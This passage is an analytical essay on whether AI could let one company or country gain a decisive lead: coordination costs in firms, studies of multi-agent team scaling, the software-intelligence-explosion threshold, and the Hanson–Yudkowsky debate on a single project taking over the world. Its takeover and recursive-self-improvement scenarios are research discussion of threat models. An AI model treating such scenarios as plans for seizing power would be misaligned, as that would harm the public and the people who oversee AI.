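A developer could also make each worker larger, an idea the economist Philip Trammell discussed in an interview with Epoch AI. Economic models of research often assume that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. If progress rises with the square root of their number, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Trammell attributes these diminishing returns partly to slow communication between brains, since people on a large project have only a faint idea of what the others are doing.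 An AI developer could instead build one integrated mind four times as large. If that avoided the diminishing returns completely, progress would be four times as fast.

Nobody knows how much of the penalty a larger mind would avoid. Under the scaling law for loss, quadrupling training compute removes only about 19% of an AI model's avoidable loss, and it is unclear how much that would improve its research. Trammell thinks the usual models are also too optimistic because they set no limit on how much work can happen in parallel. Even an infinite number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes.

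### Costs that remain when everyone agrees

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling at first but doubted that conflicting aims were the main problem. In Shah's experience of large companies, employees wanted the company to succeed, but its plan was too large and complicated for any of them to understand. Loyal copies would have the same difficulty, since each would have different knowledge and skills. If 80% of the coordination cost in the table above comes from conflicting aims and AI removes all of that, *k* falls from $1 to $0.20, and the company grows to a little over twice its size before it stops growing again.

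Dai replied that the company could split into divisions that work like separate firms, with headquarters stepping in only where coordination is clearly worthwhile. No copy would then need to understand the whole plan. Shah objected that separate firms reveal which methods work, because firms with bad methods go bankrupt, whereas divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai answered that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close any division that loses money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims cause most of the cost. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

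Divisions make a huge company possible, but much of what made one attractive is lost, because a company of nearly independent divisions is close to being a market. It keeps some advantages, such as the removal of markups, which raised profits by a third in the earlier example. These advantages are valuable but far from a decisive strategic advantage.

Nearly four months before Dai's post, Hanson (2019) had criticised the expectation of huge, unified AIs in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He was defending the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many specialised services, often from different firms. Hanson compared Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who thought capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have since studied when a firm should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it is better if the work needs close coordination with the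 firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thought newcomers to software make the same mistake as Marx and Engels when they underestimate how much internal structure a large program needs.

Dai's argument partly answers this, because it identifies something AI would change. Copies of one AGI would not have to monitor and bargain with one another as services with different aims would, so Dai expects competition to favour the single AGI. But AI could also make it cheaper for firms to buy from one another, not just to make things themselves. Dai suggested in an earlier post that even different AGIs might coordinate far more easily than people do, for example by merging their goals. If AIs in separate firms can make agreements and reliably keep them,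 the firms have much less reason to merge.

### Local knowledge

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to doubt that one mind could run an economy. People on the spot have much of the necessary knowledge, but it changes constantly and they often can't put it into words. A central planner would therefore make bad decisions even if everyone were perfectly loyal.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that this is becoming less true. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but headquarters may now learn this from sales records. AI also lets headquarters process far more information than human managers could.

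Their model compares two ways of running a business such as a chain of cafés. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ. If the managers own them, each has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because a manager could keep a fraction α of the benefit even without headquarters. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

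λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

If a chain has 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, and headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés, central ownership beats local ownership only if coordination makes each manager's effort 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. But if the managers' knowledge can't leave the café, local ownership does better in the model, which agrees with Hayek's view.

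Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each one stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the theory, although other causes, such as a wave of acquisitions, probably contributed. The concentration was also slow and produced several winners, since other large retailers soon adopted similar methods.

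Some decisions will stay local, according to the chapter, because AI does worse in rare situations with little data, a trading program can't wait for a distant computer, and the law may require a human to decide. The chapter predicts that these exceptions will shrink as AI improves.

### Would one company or country pull ahead?

Even if AI makes huge organisations efficient, it may do so for everyone. AI Impacts points out that people can copy almost any software cheaply. A new audio player can spread to a million computers and make little difference, because it replaces a slightly worse player on each one. Copies of a new AI would likewise replace copies of the previous AI. The group concludes that copying can amplify a jump in ability but can't create one.

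Judging by the formula for company size, a company that replaces its people with AI would get most of the benefit early, rather than all at once when the last person leaves. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, the total work of coordination grows with the square of the number of people, so replacing 90% of them with AI removes 99% of the work of coordinating people with one another. But if the remaining people have to approve everything the AI does, they limit how fast the company can work until they leave.

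The writer who profiled extreme power concentration for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours raised a related doubt in the discussion under *New 80k problem profile*. If many countries have similarly powerful AI, each can work out that it would do best to put a single system in charge, so none of them gains on the others. Economies of scale would then concentrate power only alongside a large gap in capability. The writer also suspected that a uniform system would be less inventive and more vulnerable, because every copy would fail in the same way.

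The point about the capability gap seems right if countries are equally willing to centralise, but they may not be. In the exchange with Shah, Dai expected authoritarian governments to centralise readily, while voters elsewhere would resist. Shah asked what the countries would be competing for, since an inefficient country doesn't disappear unless someone conquers it. Dai answered that it would fall behind in resources and bargaining power, and eventually have little influence over the future. Dai also acknowledged, as a warning, that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets on similar theoretical grounds.

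How soon a more efficient country would dominate depends on how fast economies are growing. If one grows at 10% a year and another at 8%, the first takes about 38 years to double its size relative to the second. In an earlier paper on copies of human minds, which Dai quotes, Carl Shulman imagined economies that double in perhaps weeks. If one country's economy doubled every four weeks and another's every five, the first would double its relative size in 20 weeks. So centralisation could bring sudden dominance if growth were already explosive, but it would not cause that growth.

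### Teams with the same budget

Several groups have measured how much AI teams gain from extra agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of single agents with teams. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total compute as a single agent. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. In some teams, the agents worked separately and then combined their results. In others, they talked directly to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

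Teams helped most with financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on this task, which would raise a 30% success rate to 54%. On web browsing, teams whose agents messaged each other directly did 9.2% better. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning, because each step depends on the earlier ones. A single agent has all its earlier work in memory, but agents in a team have to condense theirs into messages, which uses part of the team's allotted computation.

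Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than one agent once the single agent's success rate was above 45%. The pattern is rough, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. Still, it suggests that teams become less useful on a given task as AI models improve. Companies are likely to respond by giving better models harder tasks, on which a single agent again fails more than half the time.

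Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, but only 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked the work before combining it. A rival with fewer but better-organised agents could therefore outperform a larger team.

### When thirty agents count as two

Even a team that divides its work well sometimes needs several opinions on the same question, such as whether a proof is correct. Thirty copies of one model provide much less than thirty independent opinions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much less. (The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling together on a rope each pull less hard than they would alone.)

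Their formula comes from survey statistics. Suppose that *N* answers each have variance *v*, a measure of how much they are spread out, and that the correlation between any two is *r*. The variance of their average is

v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

The average of *M* independent answers would have variance *v / M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

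With 30 agents and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 30 / 15.5, or about two. As *N* grows, it approaches 1 / *r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number, 30 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small models with 7 to 32 billion weights. When copies of the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5, debated, their effective number was at most about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on difficult arithmetic problems. On the arithmetic, copies that reconsidered only their own answers stayed more varied. The correlation between them fell as the team grew, roughly as 0.34 / N^0.25 for a team of N, so 30 copies counted as about six independent ones.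 If the pattern continued, 1,000 would count as about 16.

Debate also didn't improve the teams' accuracy more than reconsidering alone did. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 percentage points when the copies debated, and by 18.2 when each only reconsidered its own answer. Copies that saw answers to unrelated questions behaved much like those that saw only their own answers. The improvement seems to come from having a second try.

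A low effective number isn't always bad, because agents that all give the right answer also count as one. That is probably why better models had even lower effective numbers. Five copies of a reasoning model that scored 87% by itself counted as 1.02. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions, and found that adding agents soon stopped helping by that measure too.

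Mixing three model families helped more than changing how the copies communicated. It raised the maximum from 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of multiple-choice questions, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic. This counts against Dai's argument, because the similarity that prevents conflict between copies also makes many of their opinions redundant. A company that uses AIs from several developers gets more varied advice than one that relies on its own. A large developer could train several different models itself, but it would have to make sure they shared the same aims.

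### The best size for a team

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for the best number of copies. Between one and eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first copy gave the answer. Small models did worse in teams than alone. With models of about 70 billion weights, accuracy typically rose and then fell as copies were added. In a version of the test that kept the total length of text fixed, one of these larger models scored 61% on abstract algebra with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

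These differences are less certain than they look, because each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times. The fall from 73% to 65% is four answers out of 51. The growth in computation is more certain. Two copies write 6 messages in three rounds, while eight copies write 24, four times as many. But each copy reads all the earlier messages, so the number of messages read rises from 15 to 276, more than 18 times as many.

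Human programmers know this problem from *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested the idea on teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Teams of about eight agents, which the paper calls the empirical optimum, used the fewest tokens per agent.

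That number is weak evidence about the best team size, because every team was building the same application. Customers care about the total cost, which kept rising as the team grew. Extra agents would be worth paying for only if they finished sooner or did better work, and tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality.

Wu and colleagues also propose limiting communication by having each agent report to one coordinator, so that the number of connections grows only as fast as the number of agents. If every agent can talk to every other, 32 agents have 496 possible connections and 1,024 agents have 523,776. In their tests, a team of specialists under a coordinator produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens to other systems, but took longer. A single coordinator can become a bottleneck, like the headquarters that can keep track of only 10 cafés.

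### A thousand agents on one project

Most of these experiments used small models, short questions or a few agents, so they don't show how well a thousand frontier agents would work together for months. The formula for correlated answers applies when agents all answer the same question. If 30 agents write 30 different parts of a program, they can do 30 agents' worth of work even if they think exactly alike. The results of Kim and colleagues are a better guide to such projects because their agents used tools and acted over many steps. But their experiments kept the budget fixed, whereas a rich company would build a large team mainly so that it could spend more.

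*Agensh* (2026), a September study of self-organising teams, comes much closer. It had agents reproduce existing software, giving every team six hours and the same underlying model. Across five programs, going from 1 agent to 128 raised the average score by 9.5 percentage points, a relative gain of about 49%. It also tested a team of 1,024 agents on one of the programs, Pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

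| Agents | Share of tests passed | Gain per doubling of the team (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | – |
| 128 | 50.9% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 1.4 |

The team of 1,024 agents did better than the team of 128, so on this task adding agents still helped well beyond the eight or fewer that the smaller studies favoured. But the team of 1,024 passed only 1.6 times as many tests as one agent. Part of the reason is that some work has to be done in order. If a tenth of a project must be done step by step, 128 agents can finish it at most 9.3 times as fast as one agent, and 1,024 agents at most 9.9 times as fast.

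A longer project would give mistakes more time to accumulate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, including three commercial systems, and found that success falls geometrically with the number of steps. Larger models were more reliable on each step, but reliability levelled off below 100%. On long projects, a team's main advantage may be that its members can check one another. An agent that gets 99% of steps right could complete a project of about 69 steps half the time. With a checker that catches nine mistakes in ten, it could complete about 690 steps half the time. If the checker is a copy that misses half the mistakes because it would have made them too, that number falls to about 138.

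*Agensh* found that the share of tests passed rose as teams grew from 128 to 1,024 agents. At that rate, a developer with 10% more agents than its rival would have a pass rate about 0.2 percentage points higher. The rival could also afford the larger team, since running 1,024 agents for six hours would cost about $61,000 if each cost $10 an hour.

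## AI research done by AI

Teams of AI agents can also work on AI itself. AI companies already use their models to write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and many researchers expect later models to do all of the research, from choosing a question to training the next model. Each improvement would then produce a better researcher, which might find the next improvement sooner. Progress could speed up even without more chips, much as a nuclear reaction grows once *k* passes 1. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. They have a formula for its threshold, so they can try to estimate whether AI is above or below it.

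### The formula

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a computer that runs one AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same computer can now run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months for the next doubling, the four researchers after them need four and a half months for the one after that, and progress keeps slowing.

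Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress, though something would stop it first. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Eth and Davidson measure this balance with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including training methods and data. It has doubled when AI can do twice as much research on the same chips. If *R* is all the research ever done and *S* is the quality of the software, then in suitable units

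S = R^r

Once AI does all the research, its speed is proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *R* requires twice as much new research as the doubling before, and the AI does it 2^r times as fast. Therefore

time for one doubling / time for the previous one = 2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8, each takes about 1.15 times as long, and progress slows. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

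Progress below the threshold can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling of software takes a month and *r* is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress, which includes gains from growing hardware.

### How the threshold changes a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path four weeks apart, and the quality of each one's software is doubling every four weeks when AI takes over its research. The table shows the quality of the leader's software as a multiple of its rival's.

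| Weeks since AI took over the leader's research | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 2 | 260 |

The amount of progress made in four weeks shrinks over time below the threshold, so the rival closes in, but grows over time above it.

The 260-fold lead in the last column depends on improvements that may not be possible. In that column, the leader's software is 5 million times as good as at the start, and the rival's is 20,000 times as good. If software can improve only 1,000-fold before it reaches a physical limit, the leader gets there in week 24, when it is 6.5 times ahead, and the rival gets there four weeks later. Eth and Davidson think the location of such limits is extremely uncertain.

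### Estimating *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, by comparing the growth of software with the growth of human effort:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of software) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Eth and Davidson gathered evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. For example, OpenAI found that image recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power that equally good programs needed in 2012. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They concluded that software probably improves faster than effort grows, which would put *r* above 1.

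Economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that *r* is about 1, almost exactly at the threshold. They count both people and the compute used for experiments as research effort, and estimate that this effort and the efficiency of training methods have each roughly tripled every year. Other estimates of these growth rates, which they also list, lead to very different values of *r*.

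| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining, an earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times (all methods together) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Estimates of *r* range from 0.4 to 3.3, which is too wide to show which side of the threshold AI is on. Counting only people as research input also tends to make *r* too high, because it credits them with progress that came from more experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the AI would have to make progress without extra chips.

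### What could stop the acceleration

Even if *r* starts above 1, it may not stay there. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, say that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually slows and traces an S-shaped curve. One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas tend to get harder to find. The formula for *r* already allows for this at the average historical rate, but ideas could become harder to find more quickly than that. Thorstad makes a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but it is much less useful for predicting whether growth will slow after a threefold improvement or a millionfold one, which Genewein and colleagues say is unknown.

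Cunningham and colleagues describe how a short burst of progress could end. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and even cutting its compute use to zero would only double the system's efficiency. Further progress would require improving the other process. They also warn that the acceleration may be narrow. An AI could become extremely good at tuning training code, where it can easily check its results, without improving nearly as much at other work. A developer with a huge lead in such a narrow area would still be far from dominating anyone.

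The obstacle economists discuss most is the need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, an AI that thought infinitely fast would only double the speed of research. In a more optimistic model, progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, so 100 times as much labour makes research ten times as fast on the same chips. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

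Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They give a similar answer to the objection that each new model takes months to train. If training becomes four times as efficient, a developer can train a model as good as the last one in 3 weeks instead of 12, but that leaves none of the gain for making the model better. The developer could instead split the gain by training for 6 weeks with twice the effective compute of the last run. Long training runs would therefore slow the feedback without necessarily stopping it.

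Long training runs also reduce the value of a short lead. If every model takes 12 weeks to train, a rival four weeks behind matches each new model four weeks after the leader finishes it, and the two are level for the remaining eight weeks of each cycle.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments, which would ease the shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether AI has this judgement, using eight research tasks such as choosing training text or modelling human preferences. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same coding assistant and budget, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

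The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score in less than half the chip time. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good result but only gradually better at improving on it.

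Real research is less well defined than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also tested the ability to investigate a problem, but not to choose one. None of the 540 final submissions sampled from AI models contained a truly new component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this evidence against AI.

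Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. If the recent trend continues and holds for the largest research projects, the chance that better judgement alone could sustain the acceleration rises from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

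The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

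*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from methods, which would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4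 to 9 times. Because the easiest ideas have already been found, she puts the present increase in labour at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

A faster pace doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold, because the speed-up could level off. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce an even larger gain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. In September they estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.6. That is below the threshold, though they thought the figure had been rising.

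Their estimate leaves out the gains from choosing experiments better, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. With these gains, the feedback could sustain itself in a fully automated company for most of the plausible values in the economists' model. Whether it does may depend heavily on replacing the last human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the feedback could sustain itself only for the higher values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

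The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report by bringing its forecasts forward sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of so large a speedup by then below 4%. Using several methods, they now expect that in 2027 a leading company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

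| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

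These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The forecasts are about when AI will reach this level and don't imply that one company will reach it long before the others.

### Does twice the compute more than double research speed?

A high *r* helps any developer that is ahead, whatever its size. Size itself brings increasing returns only if a developer with twice the compute does research more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both.

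In the square-root model, a larger AI system could not suddenly dominate. A company with the same staff and twice the compute for experiments works 1.4 times as fast. If AI does all the research, compute provides the labour as well as the experiments, so doubling it doubles the speed. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round, but not more rounds of learning from the results. A project that needs 20 rounds of two days each takes 40 days, unless extra chips shorten each experiment.

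But a larger developer can also train a more capable AI to do its research, which could change the answer. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's capability score. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of experiments has recently doubled with every 4.6 points. So a developer with twice as much compute for everything could run twice as many experiments and learn almost twice as much from each. Its research would be nearly four times as fast, a scaling exponent of about 2. Even if doubling the number of experiments made research only 1.4 times as fast, the combined speedup would still be 2.8 times.

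This is the best case for increasing returns in AI research, but the calculation mixes models of different ages, as some tests of Grosch's law did with computers. Newer models may have better judgement because developers have learned how to train it, not because they used more compute. If so, a smaller rival with the same methods would have much the same judgement. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled only with every 15.7 points. At that rate, twice the compute makes research 2.4 times as fast, or 1.7 times as fast with the smaller gain from extra experiments.

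Letting a model think for longer seems to bring diminishing returns. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became 38% more efficient but cost 53% more, and the uncertainty was wide enough to include no gain.

Some discoveries may help a larger developer more than a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that pretraining methods have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5-fold a year for small models. However, two frontier developers of similar size would gain almost equally from such discoveries.

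A developer with 10% more compute than its rival would do research 10% faster with constant returns and 21% faster with an exponent of 2. Self-improvement can compound this difference. Suppose both developers start together with software that doubles every four weeks, keep their discoveries secret, and the larger one keeps its 10% advantage in compute. The table gives the larger developer's lead when its software has improved 1,000-fold, and how much longer the smaller one takes to reach that level.

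| *r* | Research 10% faster | Research 21% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 times as good, 68 days ahead | 1.9 times as good, 130 days ahead |
| 1 | 1.9 times as good, 25 days ahead | 3.3 times as good, 48 days ahead |
| 1.2 | 2.9 times as good, 15 days ahead | 6.8 times as good, 29 days ahead |

A 10% advantage in compute can therefore grow into a severalfold advantage in software, which ordinary increasing returns could not produce. But a higher *r* also means that this larger lead lasts for less time. In the most explosive case in the table, the larger developer has about a month to use its advantage, and less if its rival learns any of its methods.

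## The gap between leading AI companies and their rivals

How long a leader stays ahead depends largely on how quickly its rivals learn what it knows. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008, when nobody could test their views. By the end of 2026, several companies were releasing comparable models within weeks of one another, so there is now evidence to check those views against.

### Hanson's blacksmith

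Hanson gave his fullest objection in 2014, on his blog Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepts that machines will eventually do almost all mental work better than people, but he doubts that one small project could take over the world within weeks.

To do that, the project would have to grow far faster than everyone else put together. If it started with a thousandth of the world's economic power and caught up with the rest in four weeks, it would have to double about ten times, or once every 2.8 days. By Hanson's figure, the world economy doubles every 15 years. That growth would have to come from innovation, and the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can.

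Hanson finds nothing that could give one project such an advantage. Better software may help people write better software, but that helps everyone else too. The project could keep its discoveries to itself, but innovators usually sell access to theirs, and a project that sells nothing has less money to grow with. He also doesn't expect much from a brilliant new design. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference, and researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found. He thinks most good ideas have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to use them.

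Hanson compares the mistake to imagining industry in the year 1000. Someone who knew only that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging himself an industry and ordering the whole town to bow down before it. In fact, industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He expects the same of superintelligence, because being better at most mental tasks requires better versions of thousands of separate parts.

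One reader replied that great changes often come from organising existing resources differently. Malcolm McLean's shipping container, for example, transformed world trade without any new invention in ships or ports. But this example also supports Hanson's argument, since other shipping companies adopted containers.

Hanson makes one exception, for computer copies of human brains. A copy isn't much use until it nearly works, so the last improvement could bring a sudden gain. His objection is also weaker when applied to a large company than to a small project, because a company that already does a third of the world's AI research has much less catching up to do.

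### Why knowledge might stay inside one AI

Yudkowsky agrees that knowledge usually spreads. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he asks why, if knowledge helps people discover more, the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead. He answers that improvements in one country soon cross its borders. Where little information crossed, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, one side did fall far behind.

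He expected AIs to be isolated in a similar way. An AI could change its own code directly, but selling that change to an AI with different code would be much harder, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them and build on one another. Even two AIs of the same design might be unable to trade what they had learned. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concepts about it, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

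According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in their debate, Yudkowsky has so far been wrong to doubt Hanson's prediction that AI designs would converge and sharing would become easier. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text. Researchers can also combine some related models by averaging their weights. The review does credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would come before copies of human brains.

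But companies can refuse to share an improvement that would be easy to copy. As long as a developer keeps its methods secret, it has the isolation Yudkowsky expected. It can still earn income by selling its model's answers without explaining how it trained the model. Hanson's claim that innovators sell their innovations is therefore only partly true of AI companies.

### How secrets could build a lead

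Kokotajlo used secrecy to answer the objection that a leader must out-innovate the rest of the world. In his model, each project can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones. The leader then only needs more secrets than the next project, however much everyone else discovers.

Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year. The leader makes and hides 12, its nearest rival makes and hides 10, and others publish the remaining 78. Each year the leader can use 90 new discoveries and the rival 88. After five years the leader is 10 discoveries ahead, but the rival needs only about 41 days to make or read another 10. If the leader makes 30 of the 100, the rival 10 and everyone else 60, the leader gains 90 a year and the rival 70. After five years the rival is about 17 months behind.

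The first case illustrates the mistake Kokotajlo admitted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The second case helps explain why he still took seriously a company that does 30% of the important research.

Kokotajlo also argued that the secrets would last. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, leaks and spying won't speed up nearly as much, because people will still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. A leader also wouldn't need to make money 10 to 100 times sooner. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year when he wrote, and its parent company kept paying. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one project.

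In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying and leaks cut this lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that even that may be enough.

### Two yardsticks in November 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

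The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a broader measure, the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 is only 10% ahead of Opus 5.5 on this index.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 41.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | – |
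| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | about 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | – |
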